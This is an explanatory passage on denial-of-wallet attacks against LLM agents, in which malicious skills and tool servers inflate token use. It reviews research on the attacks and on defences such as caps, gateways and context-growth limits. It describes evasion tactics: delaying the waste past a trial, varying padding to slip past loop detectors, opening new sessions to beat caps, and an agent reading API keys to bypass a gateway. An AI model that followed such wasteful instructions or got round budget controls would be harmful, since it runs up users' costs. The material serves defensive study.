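Exceeding a threshold doesn't show that a skill is malicious. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* compared 49 programming tasks with and without ordinary skills, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median task used 1.09 times as many tokens with the skill, and the average was 1.91 times.

A few large increases account for much of the gap between those figures. The 22.24-fold increase mentioned earlier came from a skill for setting up automated software builds on GitLab. Without that task, the average falls to about 1.49. A financial-modelling skill used 6.8 times as many tokens on a task the agent already solved perfectly.

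With two of the skills, the agent used an implausibly low 1 or 2 percent of the tokens it had used without them. An unusually long baseline run or an incomplete record could explain this better than a real saving. The researchers ran each task only once with the skill and once without it, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

Single runs can also mislead a developer about a skill's benefits. The GitLab skill seemed to justify some of its extra tokens, because the share of tests passed rose by 14.3 percentage points. When Han and colleagues tested a skill of the same name on ten tasks with four combinations of host and model, the average gain was only 0.8 points. A prompt-writing skill lowered the result by 20 points in the single comparison but raised it by an average of 2.9 points in the larger study. The tasks and models differed, but neither single result would have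 been a good basis for deciding whether to use the skill.

Extra work doesn't always come from the skill. Bai and colleagues found that, even with no malicious add-on present, an agent's most expensive runs on a task often involved repeatedly opening and editing the same files. Repeated checks are stronger evidence against a skill when they appear in most runs with it, match its instructions, and are absent from the runs without it.

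A useful skill can be worth a higher bill. Agent Skills suggests weighing the extra tokens against the improvement in results, since doubling token use for a gain of two percentage points may not be worthwhile. A developer can compare the two by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number that succeeded. Suppose ten runs without a skill cost 20 cents each and five succeed, while ten runs with it cost 35 cents each and nine succeed. The cost per success is 40 cents without the skill and about 39 cents with it, even though each run with the skill costs 75 percent more.

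### What can a short trial miss?

A skill may waste tokens only on certain requests. If it does so on one request in ten, a trial with five different requests has a 59 percent chance of missing the problem. That chance falls to 35 percent with ten requests and 12 percent with twenty. Repeating a request doesn't help if it never leads the agent to the wasteful instructions. Once the developer has run each task a few times, adding different tasks is often more useful than repeating the same ones.

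An attacker could also delay the token waste until after the trial, for instance by changing a linked page later or by writing the skill to run normally until a certain date. Reading the scripts for dates and unusual conditions can catch some of these delays.

Short tests can also miss costs that grow with session length. A large reference file adds little to a run with three model calls but much more to one with fifty. If the agent will work in long conversations or on a schedule, at least one test should run the same way, with the spending limit still in place.

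### When to repeat the trial

Anthropic recommends repeating all the tests and the security review after a skill is updated. For the token comparison, the previous approved version is a better baseline than running without the skill. Both versions should have similar ordinary overhead, so an increase in token use is more likely to come from the update. The developer can also check the changed lines for new stages, retries or outside links.

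Changing the model or host is another reason to repeat the trial. Han and colleagues found that 40 of 98 skills helped in one host and hurt in the other when the same model ran in Codex and Claude Code. Most of the effects were close to zero, so chance could explain many of these reversals. One testing skill gives clearer evidence, raising results by 41 percentage points with GPT-5.4 Mini in Codex, mainly because that agent often failed to install the testing software without it. The other agents usually installed the software anyway, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit.

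Token waste also varies by model. Clawdrain could multiply Gemini's input far more than DeepSeek's, so a trial on DeepSeek alone would have missed much of the increase.

Developers should also retest when they install other skills that might interact with the one they tested, or when an outside dependency changes. For a quick check, they can run each saved task once and compare the results with the earlier ones. One run is enough to notice a tenfold increase, but they would need several to detect a 50 percent rise.

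## What limits the bill once a tool is installed?

A skill that passes its trial can still waste tokens later, perhaps on a request the developer never tested or after a remote tool changes its replies. A limit on the agent's usage reduces the loss in these cases, even if nobody recognises the attack. But a limit low enough to stop an attack early can also cut off legitimate tasks.

### Five things to limit

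| Limit | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per task | Long loops | A few calls with very long returns |
| Tokens per session | Any waste above the limit | Repeated waste in new sessions |
| Running time | Runs that nobody is watching | Fast, expensive work |
| Size of each tool return | Padding | Many short returns |
| Account spending | Further losses that day or month | Everything spent before the limit |

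Each limit leaves a gap that another can close. In the worked example from the first section, the context starts at 2,000 tokens and each tool return adds 1,000. Ten model calls use 65,000 input tokens, which cost about 33 cents at $5 per million. If the tool returns 20,000 tokens each time, the same ten calls use 920,000 tokens and cost $4.60. The second run stays within a ten-call limit but costs 14 times as much because nothing limits the size of the returns.

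Time limits restrict the bill even less. Lee and colleagues trapped coding agents in loops that used about 8.1 million tokens in 50 minutes. At that average rate, a ten-minute limit would still allow 1.6 million tokens, or about $8.

Even with a limit on each run, spending can add up when an agent works on a schedule. An hourly agent with a cap of 50 cents per run can spend $360 in thirty days without exceeding its cap, so it needs a daily or monthly limit as well. A separate account for the agent helps, because reaching the limit on a shared account could block other software too.

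### Which product limits stop the agent?

Some limits end the run, while others log a warning and let it continue. tianpan.co's *Token Amplification* (2026) points out that the second kind only measures the spending. This matters most for overnight runs, when nobody reads the warning until morning.

| Product and limit | What happens at the limit | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Agent: money, tokens or time per run | The run stops | No limit |
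| OpenClaw: repeated patterns of tool calls | A warning, then a block if the pattern persists | Off |
| OpenClaw: identical calls and results after compaction | The run stops | On |
| Claude Code: estimated dollars, in non-interactive mode | The run stops after the current turn | Set for each run |
| Anthropic Console: spending alert | A notification | Set by the user |
| Anthropic Console: monthly spending limit | Further API calls fail | Set by the user |

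Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for its agent runner, describes the most complete of these limits. A user can cap money, tokens and time together, and a run that crosses any cap stops with a message naming it. The page's example allows 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. A cap of 100,000 input tokens would end the twenty-call run from the first section at its thirteenth call.

OpenClaw's protection is narrower. According to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the host's general loop detector was off by default. The guard that was on by default starts working only after OpenClaw has compacted a long session and retried. It stops the run if the agent then repeats a call with the same arguments and gets the same result. It never acts while results are changing, even by a single character, so a tool that numbers its progress messages or varies its padding would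 get past it.

Claude Code has a dollar cap, but it works only in the non-interactive mode, which developers use for scripts and automated jobs, according to documentation quoted in *When the Docs Fall Short*. In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen set the cap to 5 cents and asked for a 5,000-word essay. The run cost 15.2 cents because Claude Code checks spending against the cap only between turns, and the essay took a single turn.

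That overshoot was small, but it grows with the context. One call that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 16,000 would cost $1.40 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A run just under its cap could exceed it by almost that much. The cap also uses estimated API prices, so Aident recommends it for work billed through an API key. It advises combining the cap with a turn limit and a timeout. The example command allows $5, 20 turns and ten minutes. Subscription users have an allowance that resets every five hours and every week, and a dollar estimate doesn't show how much of it a run has used.

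*Claude Code Token Budget (2026)*, an unofficial guide from Claude Skills Guide, suggests account-wide alerts at $50, $100 and $200 a month and a hard limit at $500. The most expensive run in Lee and colleagues' experiments would have cost about $617 at full price, enough to pass all three alerts and reach the hard limit in one task.

### Do agents and tool servers have limits of their own?

Many popular agents lack basic limits on other resources. Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 widely used open-source agents with a program called AgentDoS (*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, USENIX Security 2026). It searches an agent's code for places where the agent stores data, then has a language model write requests that make the agent store as much as possible. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the agents, and 15 of the flaws are now listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

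These flaws let someone who sends requests through the agent's web page exhaust memory or disk space. The results show how a limit can fail because it covers too little, though they don't show how many of the agents lack a token limit. One agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which kept files to about 300 MB, and limited the number of messages per session. But it never deleted the files, so an attacker who kept opening new sessions could fill a 10 GB disk with about 34 downloads. Opening new sessions would also get around a token cap that resets with each session.

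AgentDoS probably missed many flaws. Luo and colleagues checked 103 of the roughly 2,000 places in the code that it had not flagged, and two were vulnerable. If that sample is typical, AgentDoS missed about as many flaws as it found, although two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Developers told the researchers that strict limits can stop an agent from finishing its job, for example when it has to download many papers for a literature review. AutoGPT's developers responded to one of the flaws by limiting downloads to 100 MB per file and 1 GB per task, and by having the agent delete the task's folder afterwards.

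Zhang and colleagues looked for four kinds of limits in the code of public MCP tool servers and related connection software. They picked 100 repositories at random and read all the code in the 95 that were still public. Only 17 of the 95 had any of these limits. Nine limited repeated steps, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited the amount of text, and one limited cost. Some had more than one kind, but none had all four.

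An earlier automated search of 3,830 repositories found safeguards in only 1.9 percent. The researchers later found a higher rate, mostly because they read more code. The first search covered a median of one file per repository and missed 16 of the 17 safeguards they later found.

The audit covered servers, so it doesn't show how many hosts have limits. A malicious server wouldn't limit itself, and a legitimate one usually has no access to the user's bill. When Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, the maintainers closed the report and replied that limiting what goes back into the context is the host's job. That division of work is reasonable, but it leaves users unprotected if their host sets no limits.

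### Why did filters and monitors miss the attack?

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of defence against their malicious tool server, which withholds a result until the agent has made several long calls.

The first was a text filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. Such a filter can catch attacks that use strings of nonsense. The researchers set the threshold at the highest score of any legitimate tool's description, which was between 39 and 94 depending on the scoring model. The malicious exchanges scored only 11 to 15 because they were ordinary, predictable prose.

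The second defence was monitoring. Besides the self-check described earlier, the researchers gave the full record of each run to two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. Each of the three monitors flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacks. All three could detect some attacks, since they often flagged OverThink, an older one that plants unrelated problems in the agent's input.

Safety models of this kind check for harmful content, and a request to repair a tool call contains none, so the result is little evidence of how well a monitor built to detect waste would work. Such a monitor could compare the number and length of calls with earlier uses of the same tool, and Zhou and colleagues suggest developing defences of that kind. The monitor would need a record of the tool's normal behaviour, which doesn't exist for a newly installed tool.

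The third defence was a cap on tokens or tool calls. The attack still succeeded against most models under tight caps, meaning that the agent made long, needless calls and then gave the right answer. But a cap can be enough for the person paying, who can tolerate an undetected attack if a task can't cost more than 20 cents.

### How many tasks does a tight cap break?

Zheng and Chen measured how a cap on output tokens affects the user's work. For each of their 50 tasks, they reran the most expensive rewritten skill behind a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the model provider. The proxy ended the run once the agent had written twice as many output tokens as it normally needed with the original skill. This worked for both Claude Code and Codex because the proxy doesn't depend on the agent's own settings.

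| Agent and model | Average token factor, no cap | With cap | Tasks completed, no cap | With cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.31 | 1.36 | 80% | 62% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 92% | 48% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.15 | 1.39 | 92% | 68% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.01 | 1.34 | 88% | 64% |

The cap counted only output tokens, but it also reduced input, because an agent that can't write any more can't request another tool call. Total token use fell to between 1.24 and 1.39 times the normal amount, but the cap also left between a third and a half of the tasks unfinished.

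Even allowing for those failures, the capped runs used fewer tokens per finished task. Dividing the average token factor by the completion rate gives a rough figure of 2.0 to 2.6 times the tokens of one normal run with the cap, and 5.9 to 11.6 times without it. But a user whose task fails can't fix the problem by retrying with the same skill, since it will probably waste the budget again.

Zheng and Chen didn't run the original skills under the cap, so their results don't show how often it would interrupt legitimate work. The variation between ordinary runs gives a rough estimate. With the spread of 1.34 used in the previous section, about one run in 100 would exceed twice the median. With a spread of 2, about one in six would. Setting the cap also requires knowing how much output a task normally needs, but users often give an agent a task it has never done before.

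### Four controls that run before each model call

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues propose that the host check four things after a tool returns its result and before the next model call. At that point, the host knows how long the new context is and what the session has cost, and the user hasn't yet paid to have the new text read. The researchers tried strict, moderate and relaxed settings. These are the moderate ones:

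| Control | The host stops the run when |
|---|---|
| Context size | Input exceeds 20,000 tokens in one call or 50,000 in the session |
| Context growth | Input grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first call |
| Repeated calls | The agent exceeds five tool-using turns in a row, three calls in one turn or 15 calls in total |
| Total spending | The session has cost more than $0.10 |

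The second part of the growth rule catches sudden increases in small sessions. If the first call has 1,000 tokens, the host stops the run when a later call adds more than 3,000. If the first call has 5,000 tokens, the fixed limit of 10,000 applies first.

The researchers replayed the records of 41 attacked sessions to find where the controls would have stopped them. All three settings stopped all 41. The limit on context growth was the most useful control because it usually acted at the second model call. With it switched off, the other controls stopped most types of attack only at the fourth to sixth call.

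The attacker can't respond to the defence in a replay, so the researchers also wrote seven artificial sessions. Most were designed to stay below the growth limit, for instance by adding text slowly or using several tools. The other controls caught these, and none of the seven sessions cost more than 10.5 cents. The researchers worked out the sessions on paper, so no model had to be persuaded to follow them.

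In one live test, the controls stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and the provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two. In a second live test, which used an MCP connection, the controls blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 legitimate four-step tasks finish.

A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens is a much simpler rule and did almost as well in the replays, stopping all six types of attack with no false alarms. It acted later than a slightly adjusted version of the growth rule, at call 4.67 on average instead of 2.33, and let through 26.1 percent of the attack instead of 5.1 percent. In sessions that cost about a dollar, that difference is around 20 cents, so a developer who wants only one control could reasonably start with the ceiling.

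### How often do the controls stop honest work?

False alarms were rare on short tasks. The moderate growth rule interrupted 2 of 1,050 benign runs (210 tasks on each of five combinations of provider and model). Both interrupted runs had very short first calls. No run lasted more than eight turns, and the tools were simulated.

Longer tasks caused much more trouble. The limit on repeated calls interrupted all 60 honest runs of 8 to 12 steps, always at the sixth turn. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that a long series of calls counts against the agent only if the context is growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the runs, but they had designed it using those same runs. The 10-cent spending limit still stopped seven of the 60.

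A separate test of the spending limit alone used 24 tasks with ten steps each. With a fixed limit of 10 cents, the agent completed 13 tasks and the limit stopped nine. All nine had finished nine of their ten steps, so the user would have paid about 10 cents each time for an unfinished task. When the limit instead rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the host confirmed that the agent was making progress, the agent completed 22 tasks and the limit stopped none.

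Much of the improvement may come from the extra money. A fixed limit of 16 cents might have worked just as well, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one. Caching also affected the result, because eight of the nine interruptions came in tasks where the run with the fixed limit came first and had less cached text to reuse. They accept that their comparison can't separate these effects.

The moderate settings are also too low for many real agents. In Dong, Lu and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary request to Claude in OpenClaw used 60,593 input tokens and cost 18.7 cents, which exceeds both the session and spending limits. The relaxed settings allow 200,000 tokens and 50 cents, but the average coding task in Zheng and Chen's study cost $2.67 on GPT-5.5 before any attack. Developers can copy the four controls but need to work out the limits for their own tasks, using data from the metered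 trial in the previous section.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing earlier returns

Shortening old tool returns also lets a host save tokens without stopping the run. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping every return in full, deleting all but the latest, and replacing the earlier ones with a short list of facts. They tested each method on 12 small calculation and sorting tasks, using models from two providers. Each task had one version in which later returns repeated the facts from earlier ones and another in which the agent needed a different record from every return.

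| Earlier returns | Tasks completed when the agent needed them | Cost of keeping everything, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | At least 10 of 12 | – |
| Deleted | 2 of 12 | 22 to 36% more |
| Compressed | 10 or 11 of 12 | 21 to 30% more |

Compression saved almost as much as deletion and preserved nearly all of the agent's ability to finish tasks. The completion figures are per provider. The cost figures include cache discounts and come from the tasks whose returns repeated earlier facts.

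The tasks had only three tool steps, so the typical saving was about a hundredth of a cent per session. In a long session with large tool outputs, the same method could save dollars.

The host compressed the tool returns with fixed rules instead of asking a model to summarise them. This avoids the cost of another model call and prevents instructions hidden in a return from influencing the summary. But fixed rules work only when the facts that matter are known in advance, as they were in these tasks. A web page or a legal document has no standard place for such facts. Compression also doesn't reduce the number of calls, so a loop of short returns would continue.

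### How Bounded Autonomy divides up a budget

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, designed a stricter system for companies that run agents on well-defined jobs, such as customer service. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The system handles the request in four parts:

1. **Verified progress.** Before the agent starts, the host divides the job into fixed subtasks, here the cancellation and the refund. The agent can plan as it likes within a subtask but can't add new ones. The refund becomes available only after the host has checked the airline's own database and found the booking cancelled. A message from the agent or a tool that the work is finished doesn't count.
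2. **One-time budgets.** Each subtask receives its tokens once. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't bring more.
3. **A gateway.** Every model call and tool call goes through one program that keeps the accounts and holds the passwords and API keys. The agent has no other way to reach the model.
4. **A recovery pool.** The host sets aside 10 percent of the job's tokens for subtasks that go wrong. All subtasks share this pool, the host never refills it, and a job gets at most three recovery attempts.

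The budget for a subtask is

B = 1.02 × max(Y, q)

Y is an estimate of what the subtask needs, based on a high value from ordinary runs, and q is the most the first model call could use. The extra 2 percent is a safety margin.

The gateway also avoids the overshoot in Claude Code's dollar cap, because it reserves the most tokens a call could use before making it. If a call has 20,000 input tokens and may write up to 16,000, the gateway makes it only if the subtask has 36,000 tokens left. If the model then writes 500 tokens, the gateway deducts 20,500 and returns the other 15,500 to the budget. The total can't exceed the job's limit as long as the provider counts tokens correctly and enforces the maximum output.

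When a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck in a loop, the host freezes it and may start a recovery attempt. In a recovery attempt, the agent restarts with a new context containing only confirmed facts, without the padding or false messages that caused the problem.

### How much did it save?

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers in areas like airlines, shops and telecoms. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but none of the new limits. Without an attack, the two performed about equally. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76 percent of tasks, and the limits changed token use by 0.2 percent.

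The next table shows the strongest version of each attack on the same model. The fourth column excludes the tokens each agent used without an attack, which was about 180,000 per task.

| Attack | Tokens without limits | With limits | Share of the extra tokens removed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool return | 912,800 | 211,000 | 96% | −3 points |
| Four blocks of added text | 274,700 | 212,800 | 65% | −14 points |
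| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 30% | +5 points |

Total token use fell by 76.9, 22.5 and 5.1 percent. The last two reductions are small partly because those attacks added few tokens. The system was most effective against a single huge return, which is also the easiest problem to prevent with a plain size limit, but the researchers didn't compare their system with such a limit.

More tasks failed under the second attack. The agent completed 43 percent of tasks with the limits and 57 percent without them, so some of the saving probably came from abandoning work early. The attack was also a mild test of text that stays in the context. Its four blocks contained as much text as the single large return, but they added only about 95,000 tokens to a run without limits, compared with 733,000 for the large return. Apparently, either the text didn't stay in the context for long or many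 runs ended soon after it arrived.

The false timeouts show that a budget saves little when the attack itself costs little. They also kept the real tools from running, and fewer than half of the tasks succeeded, with or without the limits. The five-point gain is about six tasks, which could be chance.

Recovery made a large difference. The table shows the share of tasks completed across all strengths of each attack.

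| Attack | Without recovery | With recovery | Share of the recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large returns | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Added text | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Without the recovery pool, the limits would have permanently stopped most of the attacked tasks. Zheng and Chen found the same problem with their output cap, which suggests that a cap works better when the agent gets a small second budget and a clean context. The two studies used different attacks and tasks, so nobody has yet shown that a recovery pool would let the failed SkillBloat tasks finish.

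### When do its assumptions hold?

*Bounded Autonomy* depends on several conditions that a company can meet more easily than a person with an agent on a laptop.

The gateway can limit the bill only if the agent can't bypass it. A company can keep its API keys on a server that the agent can't read. But an OpenClaw agent could read keys stored in a file on the user's computer and call the model directly, and the gateway wouldn't record the cost. Running the agent in a sandbox and keeping the keys outside it would prevent this.

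The host must also be able to check whether the work is finished. It can confirm that a booking has been cancelled by looking in the airline's database, but no database records whether a report on a meditation log is good enough, and many of the tasks in SkillBloat were of that kind. A host could check that the report exists, but a wasteful skill could produce it early and then spend the rest of the budget revising it. The check also has to use a source that the attacker doesn't control, so the host can't independently confirm a result if the only record of it comes from the malicious tool.

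Chen and colleagues based their budgets on past runs of 354 training tasks from the same five areas as the test tasks. A company with thousands of similar requests can collect such data, but a personal agent may get a different kind of request every day. If the malicious skill is already installed when the company measures normal use, its waste becomes part of the budget. The measurements should therefore come from runs without the new skill or with a version of it that the developer has reviewed.

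The experiments placed the attack in tool returns and error messages and didn't include a malicious skill. The token limits should still apply, since the gateway counts tokens the same way whatever causes their use. Recovery might work less well, because the host would have to leave the skill out of the new context. If it reloaded the skill, the agent would receive the same wasteful instructions and start using the recovery pool to follow them.
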